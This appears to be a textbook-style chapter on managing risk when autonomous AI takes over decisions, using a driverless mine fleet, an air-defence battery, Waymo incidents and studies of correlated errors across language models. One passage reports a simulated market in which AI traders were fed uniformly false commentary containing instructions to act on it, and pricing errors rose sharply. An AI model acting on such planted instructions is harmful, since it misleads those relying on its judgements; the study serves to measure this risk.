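# Managing Risk When Autonomous AI Enters Decision Processes

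## Delegating decisions to AI, and what risk management does

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong in an activity, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Armed forces, mines and process plants have formal methods for this, developed when people made the decisions and machines carried them out. When an AI system makes some of those decisions, the average result may well improve, since a driverless truck does not get tired at the end of a night shift. But the rare failures also change, and an organisation that tracks only its average results can miss that change.

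Industry already delegates decisions to autonomous machines on a large scale. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The total includes trucks that are only ready for autonomy, so fewer actually drive themselves. The manufacturer Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class in April 2026, according to Singh (2026) in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, and its competitor Epiroc had 3,900 driverless machines in the field at the end of 2025.

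The public evidence on armed forces is thinner. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists in October 2026 that AI already does intelligence analysis, target identification and drone operations, and is on track to crowd out human decisions. Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026), which reports the briefing, includes no count of weapons that fire without a person's approval.

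### Two examples

Two imagined cases illustrate the ideas below. The first is an open-pit mine where 100 driverless haul trucks run day and night. The trucks all use the same software and share the roads with a few vehicles driven by people. A controller in a control room can stop any truck. The second is an air-defence battery with a radar, several missile launchers, a computer that tracks whatever is in the sky, and a small crew. The crew can set the battery to recommend targets and wait for approval, or to fire by itself.

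The mine resembles real ones. China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025) describes a fleet of 100 trucks at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Each carries 90 tonnes at up to 50 km/h, and the operator plans to expand the fleet to between 300 and 500. At Roy Hill in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to company figures reported in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). The largest fleet at a single mine has 420 trucks, according to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*.

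### The four steps of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that a machine can take over from a person into four classes: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Together, these steps make up a decision process. Autonomy is the degree to which a system performs the steps without a person approving each one, and a system can have autonomy at any step.

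A haul truck at the mine performs all four steps. Its laser scanners, radar and cameras gather data, its software identifies a shape ahead as a parked vehicle and chooses to brake, and the truck applies the brakes. In its recommending mode, the air-defence battery stops before the last step. The radar detects an object, the computer labels it a hostile missile and proposes a launch, and an officer approves or refuses.

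A system that only recommends can still determine the outcome. If the computer mislabels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the officer sees a missile on the screen, with perhaps twenty seconds before it arrives and no other source to check against. The officer gives the approval, but almost all the information behind it comes from the machine. If the software instead discards a real missile as clutter, it makes no recommendation, and the officer has nothing to approve or refuse.

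An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank shows how gradually decisions can be handed to a computer. In the revised version on PetroWiki, the reference site of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the computer suggests several options at one level, and at the next it also recommends one of them. The person has the same formal authority at both levels, but at the higher one the computer has already done much of the choosing, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). It is therefore much more useful for a risk manager to ask which steps a system performs, and what the person at the next step can still see and change, than to ask whether it "is autonomous".

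### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of machine actions. The definitions here follow Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

With a person *in the loop*, the machine waits for approval before each action. The battery works this way when it recommends targets. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts unless someone intervenes, as the mine's controller can. With a person *out of the loop*, nobody can approve an action or stop it in time. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out whether it worked after coming home.

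People supervising an automated system are on the loop only if they can intervene in time. The crew of a battery that fires by itself is on the loop if it can halt the battery, but if missiles arrive faster than the crew can understand the screen, it is out of the loop, whatever its official role. Scharre makes the same point about self-driving cars. A steering wheel gives an attentive supervisor real control over a slow car, but it gives a distracted one only the appearance of control in dense traffic at highway speed.

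Software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, have the same three positions, sometimes as an explicit setting. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines AutoGen, a toolkit for building such agents. Developers using it can make an agent consult a person after every step, only about when to finish, or never. Even with the strictest setting, a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers, so the person can still object but the agent no longer needs their approval.

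Cihon and colleagues then scored ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, and seven got the rating for agents that never consult the user. Ten applications are too few to say much about agents in general, but they show how hard autonomy can be to score. Dream Team and GraphRAG had a similar design, in which one component involved a person while the components that did the work ran without one, yet the raters put Dream Team at the top of the autonomy scale and GraphRAG at the bottom. To assess a product that "has a human in the loop", one therefore also needs to know which actions that human approves.

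A human's position in the loop also describes only oversight. Cihon and colleagues separate oversight from impact, which covers what the system can do and where. Few people mind that a thermostat runs unsupervised, because the worst it can do is leave a house cold.

### The vocabulary of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This definition is deliberately broad and covers good surprises as well as bad ones. Safety work uses a narrower sense, the probability and severity of harm. Scharre applies this sense to autonomous systems as the probability and consequences of losing control. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

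| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | A loaded haul truck shares a road with a person in a pickup. |
| Severity | How bad the harm is if it happens | Scraping an earth bank costs the mine a repair, while hitting the pickup kills its driver. |
| Probability | How likely the harm is, on one occasion or over a stated period | On any one trip, a truck has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting another vehicle. |
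| Exposure | The number of occasions on which a failure could cause harm | One hundred trucks making 30 trips a day each make about 1.1 million trips a year. |
| Distribution of outcomes | All possible results of a decision process, each with its probability | Each time it fires, the battery has a 95% chance of destroying a missile, a 4.9% chance of missing and a 0.1% chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. |
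| Tail risk | The risk carried by rare, very bad outcomes, which an average can hide | A 95% success rate looks excellent and gives no hint of the friendly aircraft. |
| Residual risk | The risk left after safeguards are in place, which someone must accept or refuse | After the mine lowers its speed limits and fits better sensors, some chance of a fatal collision remains, and a manager must accept it or stop the trucks. |

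Risk depends on both the probability of a collision per trip and the number of trips. Even at a one-in-a-million chance per trip, 1.1 million trips a year would produce about 1.1 collisions on average. If collisions are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is roughly two in three. A human driver making 30 trips a day would need about 90 years to make a million trips.

The meaning of "severity" varies between documents. Comcover's *Undertaking the Risk Management Process* (2020), an information sheet for Australian federal officials, uses "risk severity" for the combined rating of likelihood and consequence. In the table above, and in most safety engineering, severity means the harm alone.

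### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000 sets out a risk management cycle that any organisation can use. It is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. The 2018 edition is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. Before the cycle starts, the organisation sets its scope and criteria, which cover what it is trying to achieve and how much risk it will tolerate. NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, an Australian state's guide to the same method, provides plain questions for the stages that follow.

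*Identifying* risks means working out what can happen and why. At the mine, a workshop of drivers, engineers and controllers might list a truck failing to give way at an intersection. In a simulation that Singh describes, intersections had the highest collision risk. Comcover urges organisations to consult as widely as is practical, because a hazard that isn't listed won't be analysed.

Analysing a risk means asking how likely it is, how bad it would be, what safeguards already exist, and what happens if they fail. Many organisations place the answer on a matrix. Comcover's has five levels of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and five of consequence, from insignificant to catastrophic. The analyst rates the risk before any safeguards (the inherent risk) and again with them in place (the residual risk). The residual rating is accurate only if the safeguards work as assumed, and ISO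 notes that they may not. Comcover distinguishes two ways they can fail. An emergency stop button may be badly designed, or it may be well designed but have nobody there to press it.

*Evaluating* a risk means deciding whether it is tolerable against the criteria. NSW Government lists four possible decisions: treat the risk, accept it, avoid it by changing or abandoning the objective, or share it, for instance through insurance. Sharing shifts the financial cost but does not make the person in the pickup any safer.

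To *treat* a risk, the organisation changes its likelihood or consequence, then assesses it again. A better sensor makes a collision less likely, and a lower speed limit makes it both less likely and less deadly.

*Monitoring* restarts the cycle when conditions change or a near miss reveals a problem. The NSW Government counts a major change in operating conditions as a trigger for a new assessment. Handing a step of a decision to an AI system is surely such a change, and a substantial software update probably is too.

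The matrix gives each risk a single cell, but a real hazard has a distribution of outcomes, and this weakness matters for delegated decisions. A truck that misjudges an intersection will usually cause a delay, sometimes a dent and very occasionally several deaths. An analyst who enters only the typical result leaves out the rare, severe ones. The NSW guide's partial remedy is to agree on rules for risks that have more than one consequence and to analyse the worst case alongside the current one.

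### Three assumptions that autonomy strains

In practice, the risk management cycle assumes that past failure rates predict future ones, that failures are largely independent, and that a person can step in when something goes wrong. These assumptions were never perfectly true of human decision-makers, but each was accurate enough to be useful.

Comcover defines likelihood as a judgement from available information and past experience, and there is plenty of both on the failure rates of human truck drivers. The simulation that Singh reports used US mine accident records to estimate the probability of a collision on a morning shift at 0.209 for a fleet with human drivers and 0.017 for a fully autonomous one. The lower number rests on assumptions about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, and no field data confirm it. Driverless fleets are now building up their own record, but the tonnage at Roy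 Hill is evidence only about the conditions those trucks have met and the software they were running at the time. Scharre accepts that a complex autonomous system may be predictable and safe in most conditions. But nobody can verify its behaviour in all of them, so the operator cannot be sure which conditions are safe.

An incident that Scharre recounts shows how this happens, and also why failures may not be independent. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do on reaching it. A hundred human drivers don't all fall asleep at once, but when 100 trucks share a software flaw, the condition that causes one to fail is likely to cause the rest to fail too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Standard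 guidance recognizes the problem, and Comcover warns that risks rarely occur one at a time and that the worst damage comes when several occur together. In practice, though, a risk register with one line per risk makes it easy to rate each as if it were independent. With a shared flaw, the estimate of 1.1 collisions a year could still be correct as an average even if there were no collisions for a decade and then eleven in one afternoon.

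The last assumption, that a person can step in, depends on there being enough time. A truck at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. If the controller needs five seconds to notice that it is not slowing and to press stop, the truck travels another 70 metres. Scharre notes that the communication link may lag, and that the person needs time to see that something is wrong and then to work out the right correction. Geiss writes in Global Issues that AI on the battlefield shortens the interval between identifying a target and striking it, which leaves less time for a person to step in. Comcover advises stronger controls for a risk that can strike without warning than for an equally severe one that develops slowly.

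Scharre argues for keeping a human involved, even a slow one, mostly because that person can limit a failing system's damage potential, meaning the harm it does before someone corrects it. The person often learns of a failure only after it has begun. If the battery is firing by itself and has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, the crew will probably be too late to stop the first launch, but they may prevent a second if they understand the mistake quickly enough.

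## How autonomy changes the spread of outcomes

When a mine replaces a hundred drivers with one piece of software, routine errors become rarer, but unfamiliar ones appear. A failing system can do more harm before anyone corrects it, and every copy of the software has the same faults. Each trip becomes cheaper, so the mine makes more of them. The fleet can therefore look safer on average every year and still have a far worse day than its human drivers were likely to have.

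### Fewer routine errors, and some unfamiliar ones

Many accidents happen because a human driver is tired or distracted, or misjudges a gap in traffic. Software applies the same braking rule on its ten-thousandth trip as on its first. Scharre expects a similar benefit in weapons. Under normal conditions, an autonomous system that can do the task at all may well do it better than a person.

Outside those conditions, the same consistency is a weakness because the system keeps applying a rule that no longer fits, whereas a driver who meets something strange on a haul road can slow down and think. Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle for this reason, and describes a 2015 experiment on image classifiers that were generally about as good as people at identifying objects. The classifiers identified patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.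 Vision systems have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a current truck would misread its surroundings, but it does show why such errors are hard to plan for. A mine manager knows roughly where a tired driver will go wrong and can put a sign there. Nobody has a similar sense of where a classifier will go wrong, and the classifier can report high confidence even when it is mistaken.

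### How much harm one failing system can do

In Scharre's simple model, a system's damage potential depends on the inherent hazard of its task (what the system does, to what, and where), the time between a failure and its correction, the speed at which the system acts, the ammunition it carries and the distance it can reach.

To show how much these factors matter, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist and two are hypothetical, and all four could use the same sensor and targeting software.

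| Weapon | What a person decides | If the software mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | Which radar to attack | One missile may hit a wrong target close to the intended one, and the crew can hold back the rest. |
| Harpy, a munition that circles for over two and a half hours | Which area to search | Each one may hit a wrong target anywhere in that area, and the crew may be unable to recall those already flying. |
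| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Whether to fire at each target it finds | One missile may go astray before the controller stops approving. |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Which area to search | It may fire every missile it carries at wrong targets, over thousands of miles. |

The flaw is identical in every row, so a test of the targeting software alone would give all four weapons the same score.

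Scharre describes the model in words, but it can be expressed as rough arithmetic. The number of wrong shots is at most the smallest of three figures: the ammunition on board, the number of targets within reach, and the rate of fire multiplied by the time to correction. Suppose the air-defence battery carries 16 missiles and launches one every five seconds, and its crew needs 20 seconds to halt it. It can then make about four wrong launches. If the crew cannot halt it, it can make 16. Loading only eight missiles would halve the maximum in the second case but make no difference in the first, where the crew's reaction time sets the limit.

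The last step in the model is to add up the damage potential of all identical systems in operation, since a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. Ten such batteries could make 160 wrong launches with no one able to intervene. They would reach that upper bound only if all ten met the triggering condition at about the same time.

### The same fault in every copy

Copies of a program fail in the same way, as the F-22s did at the International Date Line. They lack the variety of human mistakes, which Scharre treats as a natural protection against mass failure.

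Safeguards that seem independent can fail together from a single cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, which is ample if generators fail independently. In 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the generators.

A fleet can fail all at once only if its vehicles share a trigger as well as a flaw. If the mine's trucks all misread one badly marked intersection, they will fail one at a time as they reach it, and the controller may stop the fleet after the first failure. A faulty map update, a date change or a power cut can affect every truck in the same minute. A risk assessment should therefore list shared triggers as well as shared flaws.

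### Cheaper trips, and more of them

A mine that no longer pays a driver for each truck can afford trips that were not worth making before. If harm per trip falls by 80% and the number of trips grows tenfold, total harm doubles. Whether that is a bad result depends on whether the new trips replace human-driven ones, which reduces harm, or are trips nobody would otherwise have made, which adds harm.

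Scharre makes a similar point about military drones. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force because the drone cannot return. A recoverable drone can patrol a tense border without risking a pilot, but each patrol is another chance for it to attack something by mistake.

A small error rate can also seem safer than it is when a system has many chances to err. Scharre writes that policymakers would probably reject an autonomous weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting friendly forces, but might well accept one with a tested rate of 1 in 10,000. Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in that campaign. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, three million encounters would produce about 300 errors.

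### A worked example, and a measure of the tail

The mine with 100 trucks, which uses invented numbers, shows how average harm can fall while tail risk rises. With human drivers, each truck independently has a 0.001 probability of causing harm on any given day, so the expected number of harms is 0.1 a day. With AI, each truck's independent probability falls to 0.0002, which gives 0.02 expected harms a day. The AI trucks also share a fault that has a 0.0001 daily probability of making all 100 cause harm. This adds 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, for a total of 0.03 expected harms a day.

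| Harms per day | Human drivers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 10 days | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 100 days | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 1,000 days | 2.2 | 11 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 10,000 days | 3.0 | 100 |

AI cuts average harm by 70%. It also does less harm over the worst tenth of days, but over smaller shares of the worst days it does more, eventually over 30 times as much. The chance of at least one day with 100 harms in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6%.

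Every row below the first gives a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. It is calculated from an older measure, value at risk (VaR), which is the loss at the edge of that fraction. For a fraction α, CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

Value at risk, the older measure, can miss the problem entirely. At the 1 in 1,000 level, it is two harms for the human drivers and one for the AI, so the AI looks safer. But value at risk is only the threshold where the bad days begin, and the 100-harm day lies beyond it. CVaR includes that day, and is 11 harms for the AI and 2.2 for the human drivers.

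The mine would probably not find the shared fault in its own records either. There is a 69% chance that ten years pass without the fault causing a catastrophe. The mine would then record about 73 harms, where human drivers would have caused about 365, and could truthfully report an 80% reduction. Comparing averages is also a poor way to detect that the fault is more common than anyone thought. The AI's average would stay below the human drivers' until the fault was eight times as likely, causing a catastrophe about every three and a half years.

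The example understates how bad the worst days would be with human drivers, whose accidents are not fully independent because they share fog, shift patterns, training and badly designed roads. It also overstates how bad they would be with the AI, since few faults would make every truck cause harm on the same day. But even if the fault affected only 20 trucks, the worst 1 in 10,000 days would still average 20 harms, nearly seven times the human figure.

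Anyone using CVaR to decide whether to use the AI still has to choose the fraction, and the table shows that this choice can reverse the answer. The calculation also needs a probability for the shared fault, which in practice nobody has.

### The Waymo record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a good test of this pattern because so much about it is public. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. They were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

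An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the direction of that result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

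Greater exposure also led to more crashes in Los Angeles. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, even though the rate per mile fell. Most of the crashes were minor. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

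Every Waymo car shared a fault that appeared on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the federal recall notice lists at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, though the state regulator dates an entry by three cars to 5 November, before the change. Waymo's two recalls, one concerning closed lanes and the other police officers'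 hand signals, covered all 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Waymo told Sataua that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They are therefore evidence of a fault in every copy, but not of mass harm. They happened one or a few at a time because a car had to reach a closed lane to trigger the fault. Since nobody was hurt, the incidents don't affect the figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, which would be the same if the cars had avoided injuries only by luck.

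In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and the dark traffic lights affected many Waymo cars at once. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff for confirmation before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), but so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports, and then updated the software on every car to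 make them cross dark intersections more decisively.

The remote staff were an effective safeguard as long as cars needed help at different times, but the power cut made the cars need help at the same time. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore argued in Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

Waymo's large mileage is good evidence about independent errors, because each mile is another chance to make one. It is much weaker evidence about shared faults, because 4,000 cars running the same software on an ordinary day don't test how it handles a city-wide emergency. Reimer adds that the software and vehicles keep changing, so a car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo's record confirms the lower average and the shared faults. It contains no day of mass injury, but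 there have been too few city-wide emergencies to tell how likely such a day is.

### Do different AI models fail differently?

Mixing AI systems, for instance by having one company's language model check decisions proposed by another's, may not protect an organisation from shared faults. Decades ago, software engineers tried a similar method, in which several teams wrote the same program separately and the computer took a majority vote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that when Knight and Leveson tested this method, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues got much the same result with programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems. A majority vote of five achieved less than half of the improvement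 that independent failures would have given.

The arithmetic for two checkers is in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models fail on 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of them. If the better model errs only where the worse one does, both fail on 5%, ten times as many. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%.

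In tests of 15 models by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results suggest that a more accurate checker is more useful than one from a different company.

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. This is discouraging because organisations tend to buy the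 most accurate models, though those models also make fewer errors.

A majority vote among models does not correct errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone did not show which one.

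People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less strongly than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models of an earlier generation had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of systems do not determine how often all of them fail together, which matters most for the tail. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and the mine example can illustrate it. The failures of any two AI trucks there have a correlation of about 0.33. Suppose the shared fault struck four times as often but hit only a random half of the fleet, while the independent rate fell to 0.0001. The average would still be 0.03 harms a day and the correlation would still be about 0.33, but the bad day would bring about 50 harms instead of 100 and would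 come four times as often.

Chen then gave 67 models from 21 companies the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects to much of this literature, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher picked. Some questions are so hard that even models with nothing in common would tend to fail on them. This is a fair criticism of claims that AI companies are all building the same thing. It matters less to someone relying on a second model as a safeguard, because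 a shared failure defeats the safeguard whatever its cause. The dependence on the choice of questions is the more serious limitation, because a correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for radar tracks or haul roads.

The closest thing to an experiment on the whole pattern is a simulated stock market in Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They start from a standard result. If N traders each add some error to the price, with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

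(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first part vanishes as N grows. For seven language models that responded to 64 trading scenarios, the second part was about half the variance of a single model, so averaging over more such traders would remove only about half of that variance, however many were added. More capable models had more correlated errors here too.

Ross and colleagues then replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders. The market price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary, which put the true value 25–30% lower than it appeared, the average pricing error in a market made up entirely of AI traders rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was severe, since all the commentary was wrong in the same direction and included instructions to act on it, and the models were small or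 mid-sized. Still, it shows that similarity between models can make prices more accurate on ordinary days and much less accurate when the models' shared information is wrong.

### Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems small, unrelated failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful the staff are. These systems are both complex, so their parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads faster than people can respond.

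The standard example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

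Adding AI to a decision process can make both properties worse, because it introduces a component whose possible behaviours nobody can fully list and removes the pauses in which a person might notice a problem. The San Francisco stoppage was a mild case. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult for a support system that treats each car as a separate problem.

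Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations and attribute their success to training, constant attention to what might fail, and a habit of learning from near misses. Scharre's best example is the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by the time of Scharre's study it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. One uncertified boat, the *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard.

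Scharre doubts that armed forces could repeat SUBSAFE's success with autonomous weapons. The US submarine force is small and unusual, other navies have done much worse, and the program would have to work across many services and countries. His doubt seems reasonable for armies in wartime but is less convincing for a mining company with one site and one fleet.

Perrow's claim also has a logical weakness. Anything with a probability above zero is inevitable over a long enough time, so calling an accident inevitable does not distinguish a plant that will melt down in ten years from one that will last a million. The submarine record is compatible with Perrow's theory, because the risk is still above zero, but it also shows that the accident rate can fall a great deal. The theory works better as advice on design, since it makes sense to slow the spread of failures if nobody can foresee every combination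 of them.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Automated trading programs at least worsened the fall, though researchers still disagreed years later about what started it. Regulators responded with automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too fast. Sudden falls continued, and more than 1,000 of these breakers tripped on one day in August 2015, but each halt gave people time to examine what was happening. Scharre notes that war has no regulator who can call such a halt.

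## Finding the hazards in a delegated decision

A driverless truck can cause a collision even when every part works as designed, because its software can make the wrong decision. Engineers usually look for hazards by asking what could break. That works well for brakes and pumps, but finding hazards in the software's decisions takes a different kind of analysis.

### Methods that start from failures

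In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part, list the ways each part could fail and work out the consequences. For the haul truck, one entry might be that mud covers the laser scanner, so the truck can't detect what is ahead and stops.

A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as a collision at a junction, and traces it back through causes joined by "and" and "or". The collision requires a vehicle in the junction *and* a truck that does not stop, and the truck does not stop if its scanner fails *or* its brakes fail. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at each "and". Adding the probabilities at each "or" is a good approximation when they are small.

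HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from chemical plants. A team takes each flow or step in a design and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late". For "more pressure" in a pipe, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that these methods all assume an accident begins with a failure or a deviation from the design. One of their counterexamples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors on its legs that were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. The sensors also produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal behaviour, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

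In another case, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

A very careful analyst might have thought of a false touchdown signal, but an FMEA would not reveal it if the sensor behaves as expected. Fault trees are also hard to apply to software because they need a probability for each cause. Engineers can measure how fast brakes wear out, but ordinary software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs. Its chance of failure therefore depends on how often a troublesome input occurs, which is unknown for inputs nobody has thought of.

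Analysts can extend the older methods by counting bad decisions as failures. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) does this for AI decision aids in air and missile defence. The hazards it considers include a crew that distrusts the computer's advice, faulty or outdated training data, and a conflict between two AI systems. This is an improvement, but the analysts still had to think of each bad decision themselves.

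### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

Carmakers met the same problem with driver assistance, and in 2022 ISO published ISO 21448 to address it. The standard covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns harm that occurs without any fault, either because the design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse the function in a foreseeable way. A typical case is a camera in perfect condition that cannot distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

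Under the standard, engineers look for *triggering conditions* that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun or an unusual road marking. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to find unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis and testing, then improve or restrict the function until the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so mines do not have to follow it, but its reasoning also applies to a dust cloud on a haul road. The standard is more specific about what to look for than about how to find it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one suitable method for finding hazards.

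### STPA on one truck command

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control. People and machines give commands, and the analyst works out which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances. The example here, with invented details, is the command "proceed through the junction" at the mine with 100 driverless trucks.

The analyst first names the losses that the mine wants to prevent, such as death or injury, damaged vehicles and lost production. Next come the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two are enough here:

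- H-1: A truck comes too close to another vehicle or a person.
- H-2: A stationary truck blocks a road that others need.

The list omits brake failure because it is a possible cause of H-1. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, since an analyst who starts with the brakes may never consider problems with the maps.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A table can also show this.

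| Source of commands | Commands | Information behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Controller in the control room | Stop a truck, close a road | Map display, alarms, radio calls |
| Traffic software | Proceed through the junction, hold | Digital map, positions reported by trucks and pickups |
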